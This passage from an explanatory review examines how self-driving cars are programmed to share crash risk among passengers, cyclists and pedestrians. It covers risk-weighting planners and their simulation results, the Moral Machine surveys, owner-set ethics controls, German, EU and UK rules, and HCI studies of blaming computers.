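- Protection of the worst off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely. This follows the "maximin" rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which favours the option with the least bad worst outcome.
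- Responsibility: a discount, *r*, on the risk of anyone who helped to create the danger. It can be 0 or more but must stay below 1, so that nobody's safety stops counting altogether.

Together they give the risk cost of a path:

risk cost = w₁ × average of (1 − r)R + w₂ × average difference in R + w₃ × (greatest H)^γ

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each principle matters. Harm is not multiplied by a small probability, so the exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the harm term to a scale similar to the others. The formula in the 2022 preprint differs slightly: it averages the risks but adds up the discounts without averaging them. If that formula were taken literally, a car near three people would lower its cost by endangering anyone whose discount exceeded one third. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner should never do this, so they presumably meant the averaged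 version above.

To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area each road user could reach while obeying traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, she would have to break a rule to be there, so the planner discounts the risk to her more heavily. It also slightly discounts the risk to drivers, whatever they do, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues hope these discounts will deter pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. They concede that the software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

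The limit is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner rejects any path that exceeds it, unless every path does. In that case, it chooses the path with the lowest risk cost, regardless of delay or comfort.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because each gives strange results when used alone. In one example, the first option is certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm, while the second gives one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury. A planner designed only for equality would choose the first option, because it treats both people alike.

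### Two paths and three people

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. On path A, the self-driving car stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. On path B, it crosses the centre line and gives her plenty of room. The table shows invented figures for a million passes. Each risk is the number of collisions multiplied by the harm, giving the expected number of serious injuries.

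| | Path A: close to the cyclist | Path B: over the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 20 × 0.25 = 5 |
| Cyclist's risk | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 0 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 20 × 0.25 = 5 |
| Total risk | **8** | 10 |
| Average difference between pairs | 5.3 | **3.3** |
| Highest individual risk | 8 | **5** |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.8 | **0.25** |

A car programmed to minimise total risk takes path A, which causes two fewer serious injuries. A car programmed to protect the worst off takes path B, whether "worst off" means the person with the highest risk or, as in the formula, the person who could suffer the greatest harm. Path A also puts all the danger on the cyclist, who gains nothing from the trip.

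The weights determine which path the car takes. If the formula contains only total risk and equality, the car takes path A as long as the weight on equality is less than a third of the weight on total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all their principles equal weight in their first tests, which would send the car along path B. Geisslinger later used average weights from an online survey of 247 people, most of them men. The averages were 0.53 for total risk and 0.12 for equality, and on those two terms alone the car would take path A and squeeze past the cyclist. But the average for protecting the worst off was 0.35, and that principle favours path B, so including it could reverse the result, depending on the exponent.

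Responsibility can also change the answer. If the oncoming driver is speeding and the software applies a discount of 0.5, his risk counts as 2.5 instead of 5. Path B then has a discounted total of 7.5, less than path A's 8. So the car would cross into the speeding driver's lane, although its passenger has done nothing wrong and faces the same danger as before.

A ceiling of six injuries per million for any one person would rule out path A. A ceiling of four would rule out both paths, and the car would have to stay behind the cyclist. Waiting may well be the best choice, but only if the planner includes it among its options and somebody has decided how much delay to accept for the cyclist's safety.

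Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the algorithm in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that it takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. Rawls, for example, was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, rather than with two-second manoeuvres. Conflict between principles is less of a problem in itself, since the weighted sum is meant to settle it. But none of the principles determines how much equality is worth a given increase in total risk, so the people who set the weights make that moral decision.

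### Results in simulation

Geisslinger tested several versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The ordinary planner gave risk no weight, the selfish one minimised only the risk to its own car, and the mixed one used the survey weights. The table shows the total estimated harm from all crashes, on the scale where 1 is the greatest harm to one road user.

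| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists (part of "everyone else") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Mixed | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The mixed planner caused 47% less harm than the ordinary one. The selfish planner caused 46% less, so most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. The moral principles mainly changed who was hurt. Compared with the selfish planner, the mixed one more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists and raised the harm to its own car by about 6%.

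The results give less support to combining the principles. A planner that minimised only total risk caused slightly less harm overall than the mixed planner, and only slightly more to pedestrians and cyclists. The worst-off principle, which is meant to protect the vulnerable, caused them far more harm than minimising total risk did. It ignores probability, so a planner following it can accept a high chance of a terrible crash to avoid a remote chance of a slightly worse one. The simulation produced few accidents, however, so the small differences may be due to chance.

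Capping the acceptable risk made a larger difference. When Geisslinger added a maximum of one in 100,000 to the mixed planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. Lowering the maximum to one in a million raised total harm to 12.73. In a separate example, a car was following a slow scooter on a country road while lorries approached. The car overtook when it had no maximum but stayed behind when the maximum was one in ten million, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking.

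The other vehicles in these scenarios followed fixed paths and never reacted to the self-driving car. Vehicles behind it did not brake when it slowed down, which may explain why the strictest ceiling did worse. The fixed paths also made it impossible to test the responsibility term, since only the self-driving car could act to avoid a crash. When the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced the work, it planned road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR. Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation still listed these tests as future work.

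Tolksdorf and colleagues question whether the planner measures the right risks, because it estimates everyone's risk from the information its own car has, and other people may know less. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have plenty of room, but the other driver, who has not seen it coming, could swerve into it. They therefore built a planner that also estimates how well other road users can predict the car's movements.

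Researchers compared three versions of a self-driving car's programming in 683 simulated scenarios. A self-centred version minimised the risk to the car itself, an altruistic version minimised the risk to everyone else, and a "collective" version averaged the two. Compared with the self-centred version, the collective one raised the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on its own car.

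The collective planner wasn't always more cautious. When merging, it accelerated into a narrow gap if other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to wait for a larger one if they could not. But Tolksdorf's team set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. As in Geisslinger's tests, the other vehicles did not react.

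### A duty of care to each road user

A weighted sum lets the car put more risk on one person if other people gain enough. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and his colleagues start instead from the duty of care, the legal requirement that human drivers take reasonable care not to injure other road users. In an earlier paper from 2017, Gerdes and others looked at how to build ethics into a car's controls. Geisslinger and colleagues cite that paper as an example of deontology in vehicle software.

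If the car owes this duty to each person separately, a lower total risk does not justify passing dangerously close to the cyclist. The car has to wait until it can pass with reasonable care for her, the oncoming driver and its own passenger. A careful driver avoids many apparent conflicts between duties by slowing down before they arise.

Other conflicts arise because someone else has been careless. Suppose a man runs into the road and the car can miss him only by swerving onto the pavement, where a woman is standing. The car still owes him a duty, so it must brake as hard as it can. But it also owes a duty to the woman, and his carelessness doesn't permit it to endanger her, so it should stay on the road. Under the risk formula, however, swerving might be the better choice if the man would probably die and the woman would probably jump clear, even after a discount for his responsibility.

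The duty of care gives less guidance when nobody is at fault. If a tyre bursts and every path would put someone at risk, the car owes each person the same duty and cannot fulfil it towards all of them. A court would ask what a reasonable driver might have done in a sudden emergency, and it could accept several answers. A programmer has to choose one in advance, perhaps by programming the car to brake in its lane or to compare the risks.

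Deciding what counts as "reasonable" care can require the same calculation again. In a well-known American test of negligence from 1947, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, which is nearly the same as *p* × *H*. The duty of care mainly adds a limit on whose losses can justify whose gains. A car programmed with this duty may also learn to avoid blame rather than accidents, a weakness Geisslinger sees in other systems based on responsibility. For instance, if the car has right of way, it might do too little to save someone who has made a mistake.

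### A language model guided by Confucian cases

Some researchers replace the numerical formula with a large language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents CPW-Drive, which guides such a model with examples based on Chinese philosophy.

The researchers first had a language model extract keywords from 131 Confucian and related classics, then reduced the 40 most promising to ten principles: wisdom, righteousness, respect, adaptability, benevolence, courage, moderation, propriety, empathy and trustworthiness. One of them, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, checked the list. Most of the ten are virtues, so the method resembles virtue ethics more than a calculation of total risk.

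The team then collected more than 3,000 traffic situations from a simulator and removed near-duplicates. For each remaining situation, the model named the relevant principles, wrote out its reasoning and recommended an action. People corrected or rejected these cases, leaving 135.

While driving, CPW-Drive looks for the three stored cases most similar to the current situation, based on the positions of nearby vehicles now and their expected positions one second later. The language model uses these cases and a description of the traffic to choose one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on as before.

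Bi and colleagues tested it on a simulated motorway at three levels of traffic. Each trial lasted 30 decisions, one per simulated second, and succeeded if the car did not crash. They ran 200 trials per level and used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for every system. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| System | Lightest traffic | Medium | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system at each level | 85.0 | 63.5 | 47.0 |
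| Same cases without philosophy | 85.5 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Those cases plus an instruction to drive cautiously | 93.0 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| CPW-Drive | 93.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |

Much of the improvement over earlier systems came from the stored traffic cases. The philosophical content added between 5 and 9 percentage points, but also made the car drive more slowly. General caution cannot explain all of this gain, because the cautious version did just as well in light traffic but much worse in dense traffic. The evidence is weakest at the highest density, where the gain was 5 points and CPW-Drive's results typically varied by about 6 points between groups of 20 runs.

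The experiment measured whether a car crashed, so it is weak evidence of whether the car shared risk fairly. The motorway had no pedestrians or cyclists, and a benevolent driver and a merely skilful one could have scored the same. CPW-Drive is also far from ready for real roads. It crashed in 28% of runs in the densest traffic, and it took about 20 seconds to compute each decision, while the simulated car needed one every second.

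### What companies disclose

The Munich team has published its code, so anyone can look up how its planner compares a cyclist's risk with a passenger's. As far as is publicly known, self-driving car companies have not released the equivalent settings from their production systems. It is therefore unclear whether their software explicitly weights equality, or what maximum risk it accepts for a pedestrian.

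Companies publish safety reports, mostly voluntarily. In her 2022 review, Martins Martinho Bessa found that these reports cover many ethical issues and prioritize safety and cybersecurity. She thought they were perhaps too optimistic about unavoidable accidents. Specific priorities sometimes become public only after something goes wrong. For example, Waymo's recall filing revealed that its software could rank clearing the way above waiting for a school bus.

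Geisslinger recommends requiring companies to report how they meet ethical requirements. He acknowledges that full disclosure could give trade secrets to competitors, so regulators would have to decide how much detail to demand. A general statement of principles would reveal little. In the cyclist example, a company could truthfully say that its car considers both total risk and equality, but an inspector couldn't tell which path the car would take without knowing how it weights the two and how it estimates harm.

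### Uncertain estimates and learned drivers

Even a published formula depends on the accuracy of its estimates. The harm model is a rough average that excludes age, so it cannot reflect that an impact that bruises a healthy adult may kill a frail one. The crash data also made collisions on the driver's side look more harmful than those on the other side, because every moving car has a driver but many have no front passenger. Geisslinger corrected this bias by treating the two sides alike, but less obvious ones could remain.

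Errors in prediction matter just as much. Geisslinger's planner considers uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not about whether the sensors have detected and located them correctly. Its predictions also give some probability to places where a vehicle cannot drive, which makes it underestimate the chance of collisions on the road. The planner leaves out people whom the sensors miss, so a child hidden behind a parked van adds nothing to the risk it calculates for driving past at full speed, unless engineers program the car to allow for people it cannot see.

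Estimating risk also takes computing time. Geisslinger's additions increased the time needed for each candidate path by 145%, in a prototype he had not optimised for speed. Nearly all of the extra work went into estimating collisions, harm and responsibility, and only about 0.1% went into applying the moral principles.

Other self-driving systems learn to drive end to end, meaning a neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. The network may give cyclists more or less room depending on the driving it learned from, but it has no explicit cost term for an inspector to read or an engineer to adjust. Geisslinger concludes that disclosing the software would not work for such systems.

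He suggests testing their behaviour instead, in scenarios where moral principles lead to different paths. In some of his simulations, two principles led to paths that were on average more than ten metres apart after two seconds. Usually the differences were too small to notice in a single scenario, so inspectors would also have to measure many ordinary manoeuvres, for example by recording how much room a car leaves when it passes cyclists. They could then see how a learned driver distributes risk, but they would still need a standard to judge whether that distribution is fair.

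## Who should decide how a self-driving car treats the people around it?

Even if inspectors measure how a self-driving car distributes risk among the people around it, somebody must decide what distribution is fair. For now, the company that writes the software usually decides, and it rarely publishes its decision. Researchers make similar choices themselves. Bi and colleagues, for example, chose the Confucian texts that guide their simulated car. The main alternatives are to let the public, the car's owner or a regulator decide.

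### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, a website that a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid killing somebody, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

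In one scenario, a car's brakes fail near a crossing. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

Visitors judged scenarios in sets of 13. One was completely random, and the other 12 included two scenarios for each of six features: age, gender, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. The software also varied at random whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible scenarios, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

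Because so much varied at once, the researchers could estimate the influence of each feature by averaging over all the others. The probability of sparing a character was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. In other words, when a scenario set the young against the old, visitors saved the young about three times in four. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* ranks the nine preferences from strongest to weakest:

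1. people over animals
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the elderly
4. people who obey the law over people who break it
5. high social status over low
6. fit people over overweight people
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving

Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and none reversed a preference. For example, men also favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did.

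Countries differed more, and Awad and colleagues found three clusters among the 130 that had at least 100 respondents. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories once under French rule. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for saving people over pets, and a stronger preference for saving women and physically fit people.

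Some of these differences are linked to social conditions. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to save people of high status. This preference would make a poor safety rule, because a car that followed it would add to the inequality that may have produced it. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers. Opinion varies even among rich countries. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) warn that a car that gave jaywalkers less protection might be acceptable in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

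The visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues thought the visitors probably resembled the internet users who would adopt self-driving cars first. If so, the sample may under-represent people who will never ride in these cars but will have to cross the road in front of them.

### Approving of a car and wanting to buy it

Three members of the team had already asked Americans about cars that sacrifice their passengers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), later published in *Science* in 2016, reported six online studies with 1,928 participants in total. The results in the table are ratings or points out of 100, except for the percentages.

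| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative? | Median 19, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
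| 4 | 267 | How many points does a car that kills its passenger to save ten people deserve? | Median 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below the midpoint in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government requires it to minimise deaths? | Median 21, against 59 without the requirement |

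In the fourth study, participants rated the self-sacrificing car as highly on suitability for others as on morality, but they were less keen to buy one themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by not cooperating. Governments often solve such problems with a law, as when they require vaccinations before children start school. But a law requiring self-sacrificing cars could put people off self-driving cars. If self-driving cars are safer in general, the delay in adopting them could cause more deaths than the self-sacrificing cars would prevent.

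That warning depends on people doing what they said they would in the survey. Participants earned 25 cents for their answers, and some had just imagined their own child dying in the car, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do after a test drive. Such crashes are also so rare that the setting would hardly change a passenger's safety, and buyers may stop worrying about it. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves said that the gap reflected first reactions to a new issue and might not last.

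As robotaxis become more common, passengers order rides without comparing algorithms, but they can still refuse to get in. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* points out that even the best moral program would do no good if people declined to use the machine. Pedestrians and cyclists cannot opt out, so a company that listens only to its customers will hear more from passengers than from people outside the car.

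### Can the public's preferences become policy?

The Moral Machine specified exactly who would die, but a real car can only estimate probabilities, and people may judge differently when the outcome is uncertain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this produced the most well-being.

Awad and colleagues accept that the certainty is unrealistic, but defend it as a feature of controlled experiments, which change a few things and keep the rest constant. A realistic reconstruction of one crash would show what people think about that crash but not which general principles they hold. They also left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely, because visitors would have used it to avoid the hard choices.

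They agree that the more practical question concerns small risks added up over millions of miles, which they call the "statistical trolley problem". They illustrate it with two programs that each reduce the deaths from conventional cars from 100 to 20:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

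An engineer cannot choose between the programs by counting lives. Program A prevents about four-fifths of passenger deaths and three-quarters of cyclist deaths. Program B prevents nearly all passenger deaths but only one in twenty cyclist deaths. The engineer could produce either result by changing the weights in the car's cost function, but the Moral Machine data do not determine those weights. The data show a slight preference for saving pedestrians when somebody is certain to die, but they do not show how many passenger deaths people would accept to prevent one cyclist's death. Awad and colleagues describe their data as a starting point for studying that question.

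A car cannot detect some of the features in the scenarios. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, recalls the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle along the street. Its software apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object. Perception has improved since then, but a camera still cannot tell whether a stranger is a doctor.

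A car arguably should not use some other features even if it could detect them. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment because it gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how cars should be programmed, and offered about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. In a further study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that ignored age, gender and status to one that took them into account.

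Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of the options. The first two mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They argued that it would have been just as accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in another study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%).

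The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status. On status, the visitors therefore rejected the bias that appeared in their own earlier choices. For age, most visitors moved the slider towards saving the young or left it there, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

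Both teams found that people don't want cars to select victims by gender, fitness or status, but the public's view on age is still unclear. Each slider started at a position calculated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pushed answers towards favouring the young. The gentle wording of Bigman and Gray's third option may have pushed answers towards treating people equally.

### What the data are for

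Awad and colleagues think policy experts should make the rules, rather than voters in a referendum, but that the experts need to know what the public thinks. If the experts disagree, public opinion could break the tie. If they reject a popular preference, they can prepare to explain why. For example, a government that forbids cars from favouring children should expect outrage the first time a car kills a child to save an adult. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, members of the team call the public's role "modest yet valuable".

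This answers the charge that the team confuses popularity with rightness, but LaCroix points out that three of the Moral Machine's authors also helped write a paper proposing a voting system for ethical decisions. The system would automate a car's choices by aggregating people's opinions from the survey data. A policymaker who consults a survey can notice a prejudiced preference and set it aside, whereas this system would reproduce any prejudice in the data unless somebody had removed it beforehand.

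According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some scholars favour a "hybrid" method that draws on both the moral intuitions of lay people and the judgement of experts. This method still needs a rule for cases where the two conflict, as they do in Germany over whether a car should take people's age into account.

### Dilemmas as benchmarks

LaCroix's main objection concerns benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare programs. A benchmark consists of a set of data and a way of scoring a program's performance on it. The data for an image-recognition benchmark include the right answers, but the Moral Machine data include only what most people chose, so a program that scores well on them has predicted opinion. Researchers who then call the program ethical are substituting survey data for moral facts.

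LaCroix thinks this also misunderstands what moral dilemmas are for. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 paper on abortion. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save the same five. Foot compared cases to ask what could explain such differences in our intuitions. In his view, a dilemma of this kind has no right answer by design, so a machine cannot pass or fail it.

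LaCroix could make his argument without claiming that much. A utilitarian thinks the trolley case has a right answer, and LaCroix grants that dilemmas could serve as tests if philosophers had established that utilitarianism was correct. Until philosophers agree on a theory, a high score cannot show that a program decides rightly. Someone who believes there are no objective moral facts might reply that agreement with society is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this for researchers who say plainly that they are measuring social acceptance, but he worries about companies that advertise a car as "ethical" because it did well on a set of trolley problems.

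A study of large language models from January 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 models and versions of models, with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Most judged 10,000 scenarios in the style of the Moral Machine, and those that reasoned at length before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto estimated how strongly each of the nine features influenced a model's choices and compared these nine figures with the human ones. The distance between them is

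D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

where each *m* is the model's figure for one feature and each *h* is the human figure.

Larger models came closer to human preferences. The distance between a model's preferences and people's was roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where *S* is the number of parameters, so making a model ten times larger would reduce the distance by about 21%. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models, and the sizes of the commercial models were estimates. Models that reasoned at length also agreed more closely with people, especially among smaller models.

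A model can get closer to the human pattern by making worse judgements. The human figure for age is 0.49, so a model that ignored age would be at least 0.49 away from that pattern, even if it matched people on everything else. A model could also improve its score by favouring executives over homeless people, although the slider data suggest that visitors did not want that. Takemoto notes that the measure reflects the average of a mostly Western group, not a universal moral standard. Yet the paper describes closer agreement as better "moral judgment" and recommends larger models for uses where ethical failures would be serious. LaCroix warned against treating opinion as morality in this way.

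### Letting the owner decide

Some people would leave the choice to whoever is in the car. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor imagine a control with three main settings. The altruistic setting puts other people's lives first, the impartial setting gives everyone's life equal importance, and the egoistic setting puts the passengers first. The manufacturer would only have to make sure the car carried out the passenger's choice.

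The knob has the attraction of leaving the choice and the responsibility with a person whose own life is at stake. Legal systems may excuse a driver who saves herself by harming a stranger, because few people could do otherwise. A programmer who makes the same choice months earlier, in no danger, has a weaker excuse. The knob also allows for disagreement, since a parent travelling with a baby and an elderly man travelling alone could choose differently. But the passenger would be answerable for a decision she might have made once, without much thought, when she bought the car.

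The main objection is that the setting also affects people who had no say in it. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that free choice would leave nearly everyone worse off. Each owner is a little safer with an egoistic car, whatever other owners do. Even those who would prefer to be impartial have a reason to switch, because they don't want to be the only ones taking extra risk for strangers. Once most people have switched, the added danger from other people's cars outweighs the safety each owner gained from their own. All of them would do better under a law requiring every car to minimise total harm.

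Geisslinger's simulations give this argument some support. Compared with his mixed planner, the selfish planner increased harm to everyone else by more than it reduced harm to its own car, although the differences were small.

The argument is weaker for people who are rarely outside a car. Somebody who drives everywhere gets most of the benefit of an egoistic setting and bears less of the risk, so she might reasonably reject the mandatory one. She could also point out that the law already lets her buy a heavy car, which protects her but puts anyone she hits in more danger. Her opponents can answer that governments should regulate heavy cars too. Another difficulty is that participants in the 2016 studies opposed the kind of law that Gogoll and Müller think would serve their interests. People can be wrong about their interests, but a democratic government would still have to persuade them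 to accept the law.

Robotaxi passengers don't own the cars they ride in. If Waymo's cars had an ethical knob, Waymo would set it for thousands of them and would have a commercial reason to favour its customers. The strongest argument for the knob is that it leaves the choice to someone whose life is at stake, which would no longer be true.

### Official rules

Germany became the first country to issue official ethical guidance for such cases in 2017, when an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 rules. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals. Rule 9 prohibits choosing victims by personal features, such as age, in an unavoidable accident. It leaves open whether engineers may program a car to reduce the number of people hurt. It also states that the people who create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". *Personal ethical settings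 for driverless cars and the utility paradox* interprets this as a ban on sacrificing pedestrians to save a car's occupants.

The commission's position matches the Moral Machine results on animals but goes against them on age. One reason to side with the commission is that equality before the law protects people from having their lives ranked by a majority. The rule applies when a crash is unavoidable, so a car can still take extra care around children, for example by slowing down near a school because they are more likely to run into the road.

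In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Its chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, had helped create the Moral Machine. The group focused on everyday risk rather than dilemmas, and did not recommend programming cars with the survey's preferences. It advised manufacturers and regulators to reduce the inequality between well-protected and vulnerable road users. The group said a car's behaviour in a dilemma could be acceptable if it followed from a fair distribution of risk in ordinary driving. On that advice, Program A is clearly better than Program B, which leaves cyclists almost as exposed as before.

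Neither document is law, but legislators have since made parts of this advice binding:

| Rules | Binding? | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | No | No selection by personal features; people before animals |
| European Commission's expert group, 2020 | No | Fairer distribution of risk, with more protection for vulnerable road users |
| German law on autonomous driving, 2021 | Yes | Cars must not weigh lives by personal features |
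| EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, 2022 | Yes | The same, and people outside the car must not count for less than those inside |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | Yes, but it leaves the detail to safety principles | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers |

The EU's approval rules would exclude an egoistic setting from the vehicles they cover. They don't specify how much risk a car may shift from its passenger to a cyclist in ordinary traffic, as long as it doesn't rank one life below the other. A ban on weighing personal features also doesn't guarantee equal protection. *How does the method change what we measure?* mentions bias in the detection of ethnic minorities as an open problem. A car that recognises some pedestrians later than others will put those pedestrians in more danger, even if its code doesn't refer to them.

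The British Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which officials must take into account when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim for the safety level in the table and for safer British roads overall. In June 2025, the Department for Transport began gathering evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The principles do not bind anyone until the statement takes effect. The Act's two aims concern how safe the cars are, not how they divide the remaining danger. Program A and Program B would both cut deaths by 80%, so the government would need a separate principle on fairness to rule out the one that kills 19 cyclists.

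## Why have human-computer interaction researchers taken up the question?

Even if a regulator forbids self-driving cars to rank lives by age, a cyclist who thinks a car passed too close still has to find out why it did so and whom to complain to. Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers study problems of this kind. The field's largest conference, CHI, has published work on computers and moral responsibility since at least 1995.

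HCI researchers have four main reasons for studying artificial moral agents. People treat computers as moral actors, whether or not philosophers think they are. Designers choose whose morality goes into a machine, often without saying so. People who live with the machine need to understand it, adjust it and overrule it. And HCI researchers already have methods for finding out what those people care about.

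### Interviews about blaming the computer

People who say something was "the computer's fault" may mean it literally or as a figure of speech. To find out which, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 computer science students at a Californian university for *It's the Computer's Fault*, spending an hour and a half with each. All were men, because too few women were studying the subject there.

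The students discussed two accidents. In one, a computer that administers radiation treatment gives a cancer patient too high a dose. In the other, a computer that rates job seekers rejects a qualified worker. Each accident came in three versions: the computer worked alone, a junior person with little expertise operated it, or an expert with authority oversaw it. In the radiation case, the junior person was a hospital orderly and the expert was the attending physician.

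| View | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Computers can make decisions | 79% |
| Computers can have intentions | 45% |
| Computers can do at least one of these | 83% |
| Computers can do both | 41% |
| The computer was to blame for the error | 21% on average |

Nearly all the students explained their view of computer decisions by saying that computers follow rules or lack free will. They agreed about how computers work but not about whether following rules counts as deciding. One student called the result "a decision but not an open-ended one". Another said that somebody else had already made the computer's decisions by programming it, much as Sison and Redín argued a quarter-century later. The students who thought computers had intentions could barely explain why, although the interviewers pressed them as hard as the others.

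About six students consistently blamed the computer. Friedman and Millett describe them as holding it morally responsible, but the students' reasons suggest a weaker kind of blame. When students blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their reasons referred to negligence or some other failure to meet a reasonable standard. So they may have blamed the computer mainly as a cause, much as a driver blames a worn tyre for a skid, and accused only people of wrongdoing. Floridi and Sanders later made a similar distinction between being accountable for an outcome and being responsible for it.

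The students blamed the computer about as often when a physician was in charge as when nobody was. That is weak evidence that supervision makes no difference, because so few students blamed the computer that the study could easily have missed a difference. By a rough calculation, even if the 29 students had been a random sample, the true share of people who blame the computer could be anywhere between about 10% and 40%. The students also knew far more about computers than most people did in 1995. Friedman and Millett thought this made it more worrying that some of them blamed the computer, because even technical training had not prevented it. Psychologists have since run larger experiments that directly compare how people blame machines and humans.

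Friedman and Millett concluded that if users are inclined to blame the computer, designers should make the system show which person is responsible for the consequences of using it. For example, a care robot that e-mails a doctor about a missed heart tablet could tell the patient that his doctor set the time limit and explain how to reach her.

### Social responses to computers

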